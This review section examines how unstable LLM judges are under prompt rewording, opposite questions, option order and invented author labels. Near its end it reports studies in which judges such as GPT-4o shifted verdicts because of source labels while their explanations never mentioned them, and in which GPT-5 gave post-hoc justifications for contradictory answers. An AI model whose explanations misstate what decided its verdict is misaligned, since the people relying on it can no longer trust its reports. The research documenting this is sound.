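Hua and colleagues varied the prompts of the models that answered the questions but kept the judge's instruction the same throughout each benchmark. Bellibatlu and colleagues, whose JudgeSense benchmark rewords the judge's instruction, reply that even if a judge removes the variation caused by rigid scoring, researchers still have to measure how much variation the judge adds.

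Hua and colleagues have some evidence that their judge was reliable. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o mini barely changed the accuracies on ARC-Challenge, and Gemini's decisions agreed closely with the students' (a kappa of 0.92). But the judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether another answer matched it. A judge that looks for toxic comments has no such answer to compare with, so it has to rely more on its instruction.

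Rigid scoring could also exaggerate how much judges' verdicts change when an instruction is reworded. Bellibatlu and colleagues say this can't happen in their study because their judges choose from a few fixed labels, which is too strong a claim, since they count unreadable answers as disagreements and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave many of those on one task. But rigid scoring cannot explain their largest effect, the drop in agreement on the coherence task, because less than 1 per cent of any judge's answers there were unreadable.

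### Five wordings of the judge's instruction

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by researchers at the freelancing platform Upwork, tests rewording the judge's instruction on a much larger scale. It combines 33 dataset-task pairs with five models and five wordings, for 825 conditions. The models are GPT-4o, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2.5 and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. Depending on the task, they answer a yes-or-no question about a chatbot's reply, such as whether it is interesting, or give a rating, such as how well the evidence supports an answer.

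For each task, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of an existing prompt. One paraphrase replaced "Is the response understandable?" with a question about whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend".

They checked whether the wordings were equivalent. People reviewed the paraphrases, and three language models rated pairs of prompts as 79 to 84 per cent similar on average. A program that compares the meaning of texts gave an average similarity of 0.93 out of 1, although the prompts shared relatively few words. Three annotators also rated whether each pair of prompts required the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100. The annotators largely agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.78), but they could also have agreed about prompts that differed. Most such studies do less checking, but 76 out of 100 is some way from identical.

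Some of the printed prompts differ in content. For the overall quality of a reply, one prompt tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, while another mentions coherence, informativeness and the user's needs. A creative but slightly incoherent reply could deserve different ratings under the two. Among the prompts for comparing an answer's content with a reference, some describe every point on the scale from 1 to 5, and others describe only the two ends.

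To measure noise, the researchers ran each model five times on 100 items with the same wording and a temperature near zero. Fleiss' kappa for these repeats was 0.89. The table shows kappa across the five wordings, averaged over the five models, and the range between models.

| What the judge decides | Answers allowed | Average kappa | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reply interesting? | Yes or no | 0.39 | 0.15 to 0.55 |
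| Is the reply of good quality? | Yes or no | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.41 |
| Is the reply specific? | Yes or no | 0.39 | 0.23 to 0.55 |
| Is the reply understandable? | Yes or no | 0.31 | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| How correct is the answer? | 1 to 5 | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.85 |
| Does the evidence support the answer? | 1 to 5 | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.90 |
| How good is the reply overall? | 1 to 10 | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.42 |
| Does the content match the reference? | 1 to 5 | 0.39 | 0.23 to 0.54 |

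No model was stable on every question. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.90 for stability when judging whether evidence supported an answer, as good as the repeat baseline, but only 0.15 when judging whether a reply was understandable. gpt-oss-120B had the highest score on understandability, 0.60, but was the least stable model when judging whether a reply was interesting.

The researchers conclude that verdicts are more stable on tasks with concrete criteria than on subjective ones. The table fits that conclusion, but part of the reason may be how much the wordings differ. The prompts about evidence differ little in content and have the highest kappa, while the prompts about overall quality name different criteria and have one of the lowest.

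### Is the fall to 0.24 or to 0.40?

The paper's main result is a fall in kappa from 0.89 to 0.24, whereas the averages in the table above come to 0.40. The table has no row for the summarisation tasks, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the yes-or-no tasks alone average 0.34 in the table, while the paper's text gives 0.21.

A likelier reason is that the lower figures compare verdicts across models as well as across wordings, as one chart's caption suggests. If so, 0.24 includes ordinary disagreement between models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and is not comparable to a baseline that compared each model only with itself. The fall from 0.89 to 0.40 is the safer estimate of the effect of rewording, and it is still large.

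### No wording was best everywhere

None of the five wordings was clearly better than the others, so there was no obvious one to switch to. They were about equally good on average, even though the judge often gave different verdicts on the same item under different wordings. The researchers tested this on three datasets with public human ratings by correlating the judge's ratings under each wording with the human ones. The fifth wording did best on two datasets and the fourth on the other, while the original came third or fourth each time. The correlations differed by no more than 0.02, so this order means little.

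To find out what makes a prompt reliable, they also coded 50 prompts for features such as the role given to the judge ("expert evaluator"), length and choice of verb, and tested whether any of these was associated with better agreement between models. None was consistently. Strict instructions about the answer's format seemed to help at first, but the effect shrank and lost statistical significance once the analysis accounted for the other features.

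Prompts with more similar meanings did not produce more similar verdicts either (the correlation was −0.11). The researchers take this as a sign that judges react to surface features, but the evidence is weak. Nearly all the prompts had similarity scores between 0.92 and 0.95, and with so little variation, a correlation would be hard to find even if meaning mattered a great deal.

### Unstable verdicts and stable rankings

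Companies often use judges to pick the best of several models, and flips on single items may not affect that choice much. The Upwork researchers had a judge score four models under each of the five wordings. All five wordings produced the same ranking for overall quality in everyday dialogues. But for the correctness of answers to reading questions, 43 per cent of rank comparisons changed between wordings, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third.

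The kappas would lead one to expect the opposite, since ratings of overall quality were among the least stable and ratings of correctness among the most stable. The gaps between the four models probably matter more here. A noisy judge will still rank a much better model first on average, but a handful of changed verdicts can swap two models that answer almost the same number of questions correctly.

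### A small test with many repeats

*The Coin Flip Judge?*, in which Yagubyan repeated the same comparisons 50 times, also tests rewording. For each of ten questions, two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compared the same two answers 20 times under each of two prompts. Switching to the second prompt changed the majority verdict on two of the ten questions for GPT-4o mini and on three for GPT-4.1 mini.

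Taking the majority of 20 runs removes much of the noise. In the main experiment, a majority of 20 runs matched the majority of 50 about 97 per cent of the time. At that rate, noise alone would have reversed perhaps one of the 20 verdicts, so the prompt probably had an effect.

The size of the effect is hard to tell. With 5 changes in 20 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 49 per cent, and even that range assumes the cases are independent, although both judges saw the same questions. The answers were also deliberately close in quality, and the second prompt added step-by-step instructions as well as rewording the first.

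### Why the estimates differ so much

These studies report different effects from rewording, and much of the difference comes from how they measure it. Rewording lowers the agreement of JudgeSense's judges by about 6 points on yes-or-no questions, but it more than halves the kappa in *Prompt Lottery*.

Raw agreement between wordings can be high even when agreement corrected for chance (kappa) is low. On the yes-or-no tasks in *Prompt Lottery*, the verdict under the original wording matched the majority of the five wordings 94.7 per cent of the time. If the other wordings matched the majority equally often, any two of them would disagree on only about 8 to 11 per cent of items. An average kappa of 0.34 can be consistent with that only if one of the two answers makes up less than a tenth of the verdicts. Raw agreement is more useful to a website that wants to know how many decisions would change,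 while kappa is more useful for checking whether two prompts pick out the same rare violations.

*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) uses a recent small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to label work tasks by their exposure to automation. Three rewordings of the instruction left 84 to 89 per cent of 1,000 yes-or-no labels unchanged. The paper gives only raw agreement, so these figures are not directly comparable with the kappas in *Prompt Lottery*.

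Each additional wording gives a verdict another chance to change. In Hua and colleagues' human check, 27 per cent of questions changed between right and wrong at least once over 12 templates. Yet the kappa for the same answers was 0.81, which implies that any two templates differed on at most 9 per cent of questions. Either percentage could be reported as the headline result.

Gaps between the best and worst wording grow in the same way. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 20 versions of an instruction to sort questions by the type of answer they expect. Accuracy ranged from 55 to 81 per cent, a gap of 26 points, but the standard deviation was under 7 points, so two versions picked at random would typically differ by about 8. Some of this variation may be due to the categories rather than the wording. The best and worst prompts both list "Number" as a category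 without saying that it includes dates. Errica and colleagues found that the same omission was behind many unstable labels on a similar task.

### Ratings and partial credit

Agreement between wordings also depends on the kind of answer, as it did on JudgeSense's coherence task. On the rating tasks in *Prompt Lottery*, at least three of the five wordings agreed on a rating for only 59 per cent of items. A change from 7 to 8 counted as a disagreement, just like a change from 1 to 10. Counting near misses as agreement makes a large difference. In *Global Automation Atlas*, 96 to 98 per cent of the graded labels stayed within one step of the original after a rewording.

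The way agreement was scored affects one of Liu's main conclusions. Liu found that labels were much steadier when the models rated the truth of political claims than when they sorted questions, and suggests that tasks based on factual knowledge are more stable than tasks of interpretation. Some of the extra stability comes from scoring the two tasks differently. Sorting a question into another category counted as complete disagreement, while a nearby rating on the six-point truth scale earned partial credit. Two prompts whose truth ratings always differed by one step would still have an agreement of 0.8.

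### Which rewordings, and which texts?

Studies also differ in how far their rewordings depart from the original. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compared several kinds of change to one prompt about investors. Replacing words with synonyms moved the annotations by about 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Turning verbs into nouns moved them by 16.5 points, and rearranging the clauses put them 8 to 28 points away from the other versions. This ranking of effects may not hold for other prompts, but it is a reason to be careful with the word "paraphrase", which covers all of these changes.

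How far verdicts move also depends on the texts being judged. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested 64 versions of a prompt on each text and found that the models' labels often varied more on texts that people found ambiguous, though the strength and even the direction of this relationship depended on the model. A test set full of borderline texts will therefore tend to produce more flips than a typical day's comments on a newspaper's website, most of which are probably easy to classify.

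Averages can hide large effects on single items. A technical report from the Wharton School compared polite and commanding versions of questions put to GPT-4o models, with 100 runs per question. Switching between "Please" and "I order" changed accuracy on some questions by up to 60 percentage points. Accuracy rose on some questions and fell on others, so the differences largely cancelled out over the whole set. A researcher who needs only the average could ignore the effect, but it matters to someone whose comment is removed by a moderation system, because the removal depends on a single verdict.

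### Are newer models steadier?

The 76-point gap comes from a model released in 2023, and studies of recent judges found nothing close to it. This is only partly a sign of progress, because Hua and colleagues found that changing the scoring method removed most of the variation even for Llama 2. The recent studies also measure agreement between verdicts instead of accuracy, so their figures are not directly comparable with the early ones.

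*Prompt Lottery* describes sensitivity to wording as universal across older and frontier models, but its evidence for the newer ones is thin. The researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 the same 400 examples with five prompts each, and report how well the two models agreed with each other: kappa was 0.82 on tasks with objective answers, 0.68 on dialogue and 0.25 on summaries. But two models can disagree about summaries even if neither ever changes its verdict when the prompt changes. Testing whether GPT-5.1 is steadier than GPT-4o would require comparing each model's own verdicts across prompts.

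## Do opposite questions about the same text get consistent answers?

Opposite questions are a clearer test of consistency than paraphrases, which may differ slightly in meaning. A judge that answers "yes" to "Is this text toxic?" should answer "no" to "Is this text non-toxic?" In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges on pairs like this. They call the effect of reversing the question framing bias, although negating a question is different from describing the same outcome as lives saved or lives lost, as Tversky and Kahneman did.

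### Fourteen judges, four tasks

The judges decided whether 1,000 answers to factual questions were truthful, whether 1,000 texts were toxic and whether 1,000 sentences were grammatical. Another 300 items involved jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chatbot help with something it should refuse. For these, one question was whether the chatbot's response gave concrete guidance towards the forbidden goal, and the opposite was whether it avoided doing so. Every prompt told the judge to think step by step, give a one-sentence reason and answer yes or no.

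A judge is inconsistent on an item if it gives the same answer to both questions. The table shows the percentage of items on which each of eight judges was inconsistent. The last column shows each judge's leaning towards "yes" (positive) or "no" (negative) in percentage points.

| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks | Toxicity | Grammar | Average | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 5.69 | −0.83 |
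| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.77 | −1.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7.00 | +2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 10.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 7.61 | −0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 7.89 | +2.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8 | 12.7 | 70.9 | 4.3 | 26.42 | −3.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7 | 63.0 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 59.51 | −18.22 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4 | 80.1 | 34.2 | 91.6 | 66.29 | +0.19 |

GPT-5-mini has the lowest average contradiction rate only because the average gives the 300 jailbreak items the same total weight as the 1,000 items in each of the other tasks. If every item counts equally, GPT-5 contradicted itself on about 4.7 per cent of items and GPT-5-mini on about 5.5 per cent.

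A judge that tossed a coin for every answer would contradict itself half the time. The two smallest models in the table contradicted themselves more often than that, so they must have had some tendency to give both questions the same answer, perhaps because they overlooked the negation or had a default answer. Larger models can also fail badly on a single task. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 71 per cent of the toxicity items but only 4 per cent of the grammar items.

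Across all 14 judges, inconsistency averaged about 25 per cent on jailbreaks and truthfulness and 17 to 18 per cent on toxicity and grammar. The weakest models account for much of this. The four OpenAI judges' averages ranged from 3.6 per cent on toxicity to 9.8 per cent on jailbreaks.

In one case, GPT-5 contradicted itself about a chatbot's response to a request for a video game glorifying violence against civilians. When asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, GPT-5 said yes, because the response described missions, weapons and other design elements. When asked whether the response avoided giving such guidance, GPT-5 also said yes, because the description was generic. Hwang and colleagues interpret this as GPT-5 justifying an answer after the fact. The response may also have been a borderline case, because the prompt didn't define how specific "concrete" guidance has to be.

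### Acquiescence and its arithmetic

*Acquiescence* is the tendency to answer yes or agree regardless of what is being asked or stated. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate that the effect is around 10 per cent in surveys of people. Detecting it requires a pair of opposite questions about the same text, because a judge that often says "toxic" in response to a single question may simply have been given many toxic comments.

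Suppose the newspaper's judge looks at 100 comments and answers "yes" 60 times to "Is it toxic?" and 44 times to "Is it non-toxic?" That makes 104 yes answers for 100 comments, so at least four comments got "yes" to both. In general, for $N$ items,

$$Y_{\text{toxic}} + Y_{\text{non-toxic}} - N = D_{\text{yes}} - D_{\text{no}},$$

where the $Y$s count the yes answers to each question, and $D_{\text{yes}}$ and $D_{\text{no}}$ count the items with two yes or two no answers. The totals reveal only the difference between the two kinds of contradiction. The judge could have given four double yeses and no double noes, or 44 double yeses and 40 double noes. In the second case it would have contradicted itself on 84 comments. Finding out which happened requires comparing the answers item by item.

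The leaning in the table is half this difference, as a percentage of all items, so the newspaper's judge would score +2. Llama 3.2 1B scores close to zero even though it contradicted itself on most items, because it gave almost as many double yeses as double noes. A judge's leaning and inconsistency together give the number of double yeses and the number of double noes. Qwen 2.5 3B answered "no" to both questions on roughly 48 per cent of items and "yes" to both on 11 per cent. GPT-5 contradicted itself on about 156 of the 3,300 items, and about 124 of these were double noes.

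### When every question points the same way

Ordinary rewordings can't detect acquiescence, because a judge that always says "yes" is perfectly consistent across them. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, gave five models 200 opinion questions, each with five paraphrases, and allowed only the answers "Yes", "No" and "Neither". DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each gave their most common answer to a question on about 90 to 91 per cent of its paraphrases. This measure somewhat overstates consistency, since it can't fall below 40 per cent with three possible answers and five paraphrases.

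Cohen's kappa between answers to the original questions and answers to their paraphrases was 0.64 to 0.67 for these three models, but only about 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Those two still had high raw consistency and agreed with each other 93 per cent of the time, so one answer probably dominated. Asking them opposite questions would help to show whether they were giving opinions or defaulting to one answer.

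Some of the paraphrases also differ in meaning. "Should governments eliminate tuition fees for university-level education?" is in the same group as a question about whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". Someone who favours generous grants could answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. Only one researcher checked the paraphrases, and the study had no baseline from repeating the same question in the same words.

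### Do the leanings run in families?

In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, all four Llama models leaned towards "yes", all four OpenAI models leaned towards "no", and the Qwen models were mixed. Hwang and colleagues suggest that each family has its own leaning, possibly because of training. The leanings are small except in Qwen 2.5 3B, and Llama 3.2 1B's +0.19 could easily be due to chance.

Braun concluded that models lean towards "no" in English. This seems to contradict Hwang and colleagues' study, in which two of the same models, both Llama, leaned towards "yes". Braun gave five models 3,394 English questions about legal texts. A neutral version asked, for example, whether a clause was "valid" or "void". Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Compared with the neutral version, most of the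 yes-or-no versions produced more noes.

Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" versions with each other instead shows both Llama models leaning towards "yes". Llama 3.3 70B said "yes" 1,289 times when asked whether it agreed and 3,125 times when asked whether it disagreed. The total of 4,414 is 1,020 more than the number of questions, so at least 1,020 questions got "yes" both times. For Llama 3.1 8B, the minimum is 889. GPT-4o leaned slightly towards "no", with 59 fewer "yes" answers in total than there were questions. All three models therefore lean in the same direction as in Hwang and colleagues' study. Braun's neutral version always listed the option corresponding to "yes" first, so a preference for the first option could have made the "agree" and "disagree" versions look biased towards "no".

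Model family is also a poor predictor of whether a model leans towards "yes" or "no" on other tasks. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on questions such as whether someone who will "probably" be at a party "might" be there. They measured leaning towards "yes" as accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct minus accuracy where "no" is correct. Within the Qwen 3 family, the smallest model scored +0.84, the 4-billion-parameter version −0.57 and the 8-billion one +0.28. Llama 3.2 3B leaned strongly towards "no" (−0.51).

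### Other explanations for the contradictions

Random variation explains little of the inconsistency in at least one judge. When Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini three times on identical prompts, its answers disagreed on 0.8 per cent of items, compared with 5.69 per cent for opposite questions. If anything, the 0.8 per cent figure overstates the noise, since three runs have more chances to disagree than two. The other 13 judges have no repeat-run baseline.

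The two questions also may not be exact opposites. Hwang and colleagues' prompts don't define "toxic", so a judge could reserve "toxic" for abuse and "non-toxic" for friendly comments, and then answer "no" to both questions about a sarcastic remark. A response that gives a few vague hints about how to commit a crime might not give concrete guidance, but it doesn't clearly avoid giving it either. However, "grammatically correct" and "grammatically incorrect" are close to exact opposites, and GPT-5-mini contradicted itself more often on grammar than on toxicity, so gaps between the terms are unlikely to be the main cause of that model's contradictions.

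Negated questions can also be harder to understand. Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" with versions that used "not correct" and "not valid". Average accuracy was 52.3 per cent with "incorrect" and "invalid" and 33.6 per cent with "not". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5 to 17.5 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while its share of yes answers rose from 23.5 to 84.5 per cent. In English, "Is it not correct that...?" often invites agreement, so Sonnet may have understood the question as many people would. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) also reports that many models say "yes" more often when a question seeks agreement.

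Models also have trouble with negation in statements. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), open-source models disagreed with "They should NOT rob the store" 80 per cent of the time. With positive wording ("should"), they endorsed the proposed actions about as often as commercial models did.

Hwang and colleagues used "not" in the negated question only for the truthfulness task. The toxicity question used "non-toxic" and the grammar question used "incorrect". Qwen 2.5 7B contradicted itself on 22 per cent of truthfulness items but only about 6 per cent of toxicity and grammar items, as one would expect if "not" were harder to interpret. The gap was much smaller for the OpenAI judges, perhaps because they interpret negations better, especially when they reason first. Hasan and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could. The tasks also differ in other ways, so a proper test would use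 all three kinds of negation on the same texts.

### Option order and labels

Hwang and colleagues' prompts always list "Yes" before "No", so a leaning towards "yes" could be a preference for whichever option comes first. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (Brucks and Toubia, 2025) separates such effects in an experiment on a 2023 version of GPT-4. The model was given three sets of items, such as three lists of five countries, and chose which of the last two was closer to the first, or farther from it. Five features of the prompt varied independently: whether the labels were letters or symbols, the order of the labels, the order of the sets, whether the question said "closer" or "farther", and whether it asked for an explanation. This gave 32 versions for each of 180 triplets of sets.

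GPT-4 chose the first option 63 per cent of the time and the label "B" over "C" 74 per cent of the time. Both figures should have been about 50 per cent, because every set appeared equally often in each position and with each label. "Closer" and "farther" are opposite questions, yet GPT-4 chose "B" 80 per cent of the time for "closer" and 69 per cent for "farther". Since those two figures add up to 149 per cent, it must have named B as both the closer and the farther set in at least about 49 per cent of the matched pairs of prompts.

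Removing a preference for one label could strengthen the preference for the first option. With symbols as labels, GPT-4 chose "%" over "\*" only 54 per cent of the time, but its preference for the first option rose from 54 to 73 per cent. Asking for an explanation reduced both preferences in GPT-4 but increased the older GPT-3's preference for the first option. Telling GPT-4 that the order and labels were random made almost no difference.

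When the majority answer over all 32 versions was taken, each of the two sets was chosen almost exactly 50 per cent of the time. The design nearly guarantees this, because a preference for a position or label helps both sets equally. Taking the majority answer also improved GPT-4's accuracy when its choices were compared with a rough automatic measure of word similarity, which is better evidence that the method helps.

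### The word, its position or the act of agreeing

A model that answers "yes" to opposite questions might favour the word "yes", the first option or agreement itself. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these possibilities for ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, mainly on 18 moral dilemmas. Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and, in a separate session, whether it opposed it. Some prompts varied whether "yes" or "no" came first, and others replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B. If a model still favours the affirmative answer when that answer's label and position vary, its bias must be towards agreement itself.

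Huang's main score runs from −1, for answering "no" to both questions every time, to +1, for answering "yes" to both every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91, although some of its data were incomplete. A preference for the word "no" contributed −0.70 to that score, and a preference for the last option contributed −0.21. Sonnet's preference for the negative answer disappeared with neutral labels, so a lack of opinion can't explain its result, even though someone with no opinion could reasonably neither approve nor oppose.

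GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, looked almost unbiased on the ordinary yes-or-no questions, with a score of −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative answer. A preference for the word "no" may have hidden a tendency to agree. The small leanings that Hwang and colleagues found in older OpenAI models could also be the sum of larger, opposing ones.

These preferences mattered most when a model was nearly undecided. Huang estimated each model's view of every dilemma from separate numerical ratings. The models mostly answered opposite questions consistently when the ratings were clearly on one side, and the contradictions were concentrated in dilemmas with ratings near the middle.

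## Does it matter who the model is told wrote the text, and does the model say so?

A judge's verdict can also change when only the supposed author of the text changes. The political scientists Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer tested this on people in an experiment published in 2018. Ten coders labelled 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) repeated the experiment with four language models in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*.

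### Party labels on immigration statements

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer removed everything that identified the party behind a statement, then inserted a party name at random, or none. "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could become "We Greens stand for...", or the inserted name could be that of the centre-left Social Democrats (SPÖ), the centre-right People's Party (ÖVP) or the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ).

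The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. They got the same instructions as the human coders, but each model labelled all five versions of every statement ten times at temperature zero. Vallejo Vera and Driggers used the most common of the ten labels as the model's final label.

Compared with no party name, the Green cue raised the share of positive labels by 13.9 percentage points and the SPÖ cue raised it by 6.7. The FPÖ cue raised the share of negative labels by 17.2 points, from about a third to a half. The ÖVP cue also shifted labels towards negative, but only by about 2 points, which was statistically significant only after adjustment for differences between statements. The human coders had shifted their labels for the two parties at the extremes, the Greens and the FPÖ, but not for the two in the centre.

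Random variation can't explain these shifts. The Llama models gave almost identical labels in all ten runs, and even GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least consistent of the four, had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 between runs. The changes also matched each party's reputation. When GPT-4o had called a statement neutral, adding the SPÖ's name changed the label to positive in 18 per cent of cases and to negative in none. The human coders' neutral labels changed to positive about as often as to negative, as expected from noise.

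Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that the language models are more sensitive to party cues than people are. In a statistical model that adjusts for each statement's content and estimates the effect on a typical one, the Green cue raised the human coders' positive labels by 22 points and the language models' by 45.6. The language models' average increase of 13.9 points isn't comparable with the 22, because it covers all the statements, including many that are so clearly for or against immigration that a party name could hardly matter.

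Some of that gap is probably due to noise in the human data. Ten people disagree with one another for many reasons, which blurs their response to a party name. The response shows more clearly in the models' labels because each is the most common label from ten nearly identical runs. The models' response to the SPÖ is better evidence of a real difference between models and people, since the estimate for people was almost exactly zero.

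### Telling the models to ignore the party

Party cues still influenced the labels when Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in the published version of *LLMs as annotators*, told the models to disregard the party. The Green and SPÖ cues had a somewhat larger effect than under the original instruction. The same happened when they told the models to answer as an average citizen or as one with little information. None of the three instructions significantly changed the labels of statements without a party name.

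They also ran the experiment on 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, most of them about less divisive issues. Which party was named as the source made no systematic difference, probably because the models have learned what each party thinks of immigration but not what it thinks of, say, a routine budget matter. But naming any party at all led GPT-3.5 Turbo to give more negative labels and GPT-4o to give fewer. Someone who compared only "party named" with "no party named" could mistake this for a bias against the party.

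### "A person from China"

Nationality can have a similar effect. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write short statements of what they considered the right position on 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates, healthcare systems and the war in Ukraine. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large each wrote 50 statements per topic, 4,800 in total.

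Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1, under ten conditions. In one condition, the prompt named no source. The other nine attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name. This gave 192,000 ratings.

When no source was given, average agreement was above 90 per cent for every pairing of a judge with a writer. Germani and Spitale take this as evidence that the models don't have sharply different ideologies. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model asked for the right position on a controversial topic tends to write something moderate, and most readers would agree with much of it. The models differed more when the statements took sides. For example, DeepSeek's average agreement with Grok's statements on Taiwan's sovereignty was only 56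 per cent.

Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered the ratings of all four models. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model of the four, reacted most, with a fall of 6.2 points across all topics. The effect was much larger on the three topics grouped as politics and international relations (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza):

| Judge | Change in agreement on these three topics, in points |
|---|---|
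| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 |
| Mistral Large | −4.5 (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 |

These three topics make up an eighth of the statements, so they account for about half of DeepSeek's overall fall. Among the three, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 23.2 points on Ukraine but rose by 1.2 on Gaza. Since each topic had the same number of statements, the fall on Taiwan must have been around 51 points. There was no visible effect on environmental topics.

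Two cases suggest why the stated author affected the scores. DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85 per cent when the author was "a person" and at 0 when the author was "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 gave a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95 per cent when it came from "a person" and 0 when it came from "a person from the USA", on the grounds that it did not fit the American system. In both cases the model seems to have judged whether such a person would make the statement instead of whether it agreed with it.

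Germani and Spitale therefore describe the effect as a procedural shortcut, not hostility to Chinese people. They also consider another explanation, that developers trained the models to follow official positions on sensitive subjects. DeepSeek's written reasoning gives this some support because it weighed the quality of an argument against the Chinese government's view. The two explanations are hard to separate for DeepSeek, but the second doesn't easily explain Grok's answer about American healthcare.

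Labels that only distinguished people from machines had very small effects. Attributing the text to an unspecified language model lowered agreement by 0.9 points for Mistral, 0.5 for DeepSeek and 0.3 for Grok, and raised it by 0.6 for o3-mini. In *LLM judgement*, the University of Zurich's press release about the study, Spitale recommends language models as "useful assistants, but never judges". This is a strong conclusion to draw from effects that were large on a few geopolitical questions and small or absent on most others.

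### Measuring the shift and the silence

DeepSeek's explanations mentioned the author's nationality, so any reader would have noticed the problem. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) measured how often models' explanations mention what they were told about a text's source. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of texts and asked which was better and why. One hundred pairs were answers to factual questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and another hundred were short stories.

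Under each pair of texts, the prompt gave an invented label for each text. The label gave either a source (a human author, a human expert, a language model or unknown) or a date (2025 or 1950). The judges saw every pair twice, with the texts in the same order but the labels swapped.

The *verdict shift rate* is supposed to be the share of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped. What the researchers actually calculate is the difference between two percentages. For labels $a$ and $b$,

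$$\text{VSR} = P(\text{first text wins} \mid a, b) - P(\text{first text wins} \mid b, a),$$

where $(a, b)$ means that the first text has label $a$ and the second has label $b$. GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 72 per cent of the time when it was the one dated 2025, and 42 per cent of the time when it was the one dated 1950. The verdict shift rate is therefore 30 points.

The verdict shift rate is a net figure. If 40 verdicts out of 100 flip in favour of the newer label and 10 flip against it, the verdict shift rate is 30 points but the flip rate is 50 per cent. The flip rate can be much higher than the verdict shift rate, but never lower. Random flips tend to cancel out in a net figure, as does any general preference for the first text, so the verdict shift rate depends less on a repeat baseline than an ordinary flip rate does.

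The *cue acknowledgement rate* is the share of explanations that explicitly mention the label. In *The Silent Judge*, it was zero for both judges, every label and both kinds of text. The explanations instead referred to qualities such as clarity and completeness.

A low rate of mentioning the label doesn't necessarily indicate concealment, because a label that made no difference doesn't need a mention. But a verdict shift rate of 30 points means that at least 30 of the 100 pairs got a different winner after the swap. In each of those pairs, the label must have decided at least one of the two verdicts, because without labels the judge would have picked only one winner. A judge that mentioned the label whenever it was decisive would have done so in at least 30 of its 200 explanations, or 15 per cent, but GPT-4o mentioned it in none.

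### Expert, human, model, unknown

The researchers report that the models had a clear order of preference among the source labels: expert, human, language model, then unknown source. The table gives the verdict shift rates in favour of the first label in each comparison.

| Texts | Judge | Human over unknown | Human over model | Model over unknown | 2025 over 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | GPT-4o | 7 | 4 | 4 | 30 |
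| Factual answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 6 | 5 | 16 |
| Stories | GPT-4o | 14 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 22 | 5 | 4 |

Many of these figures are too small to mean much on their own. A shift of 4 points could come from seven flips in one direction and three in the other, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance about a third of the time. But all twelve comparisons of authors shift in the same direction, which would be surprising if the labels had no effect.

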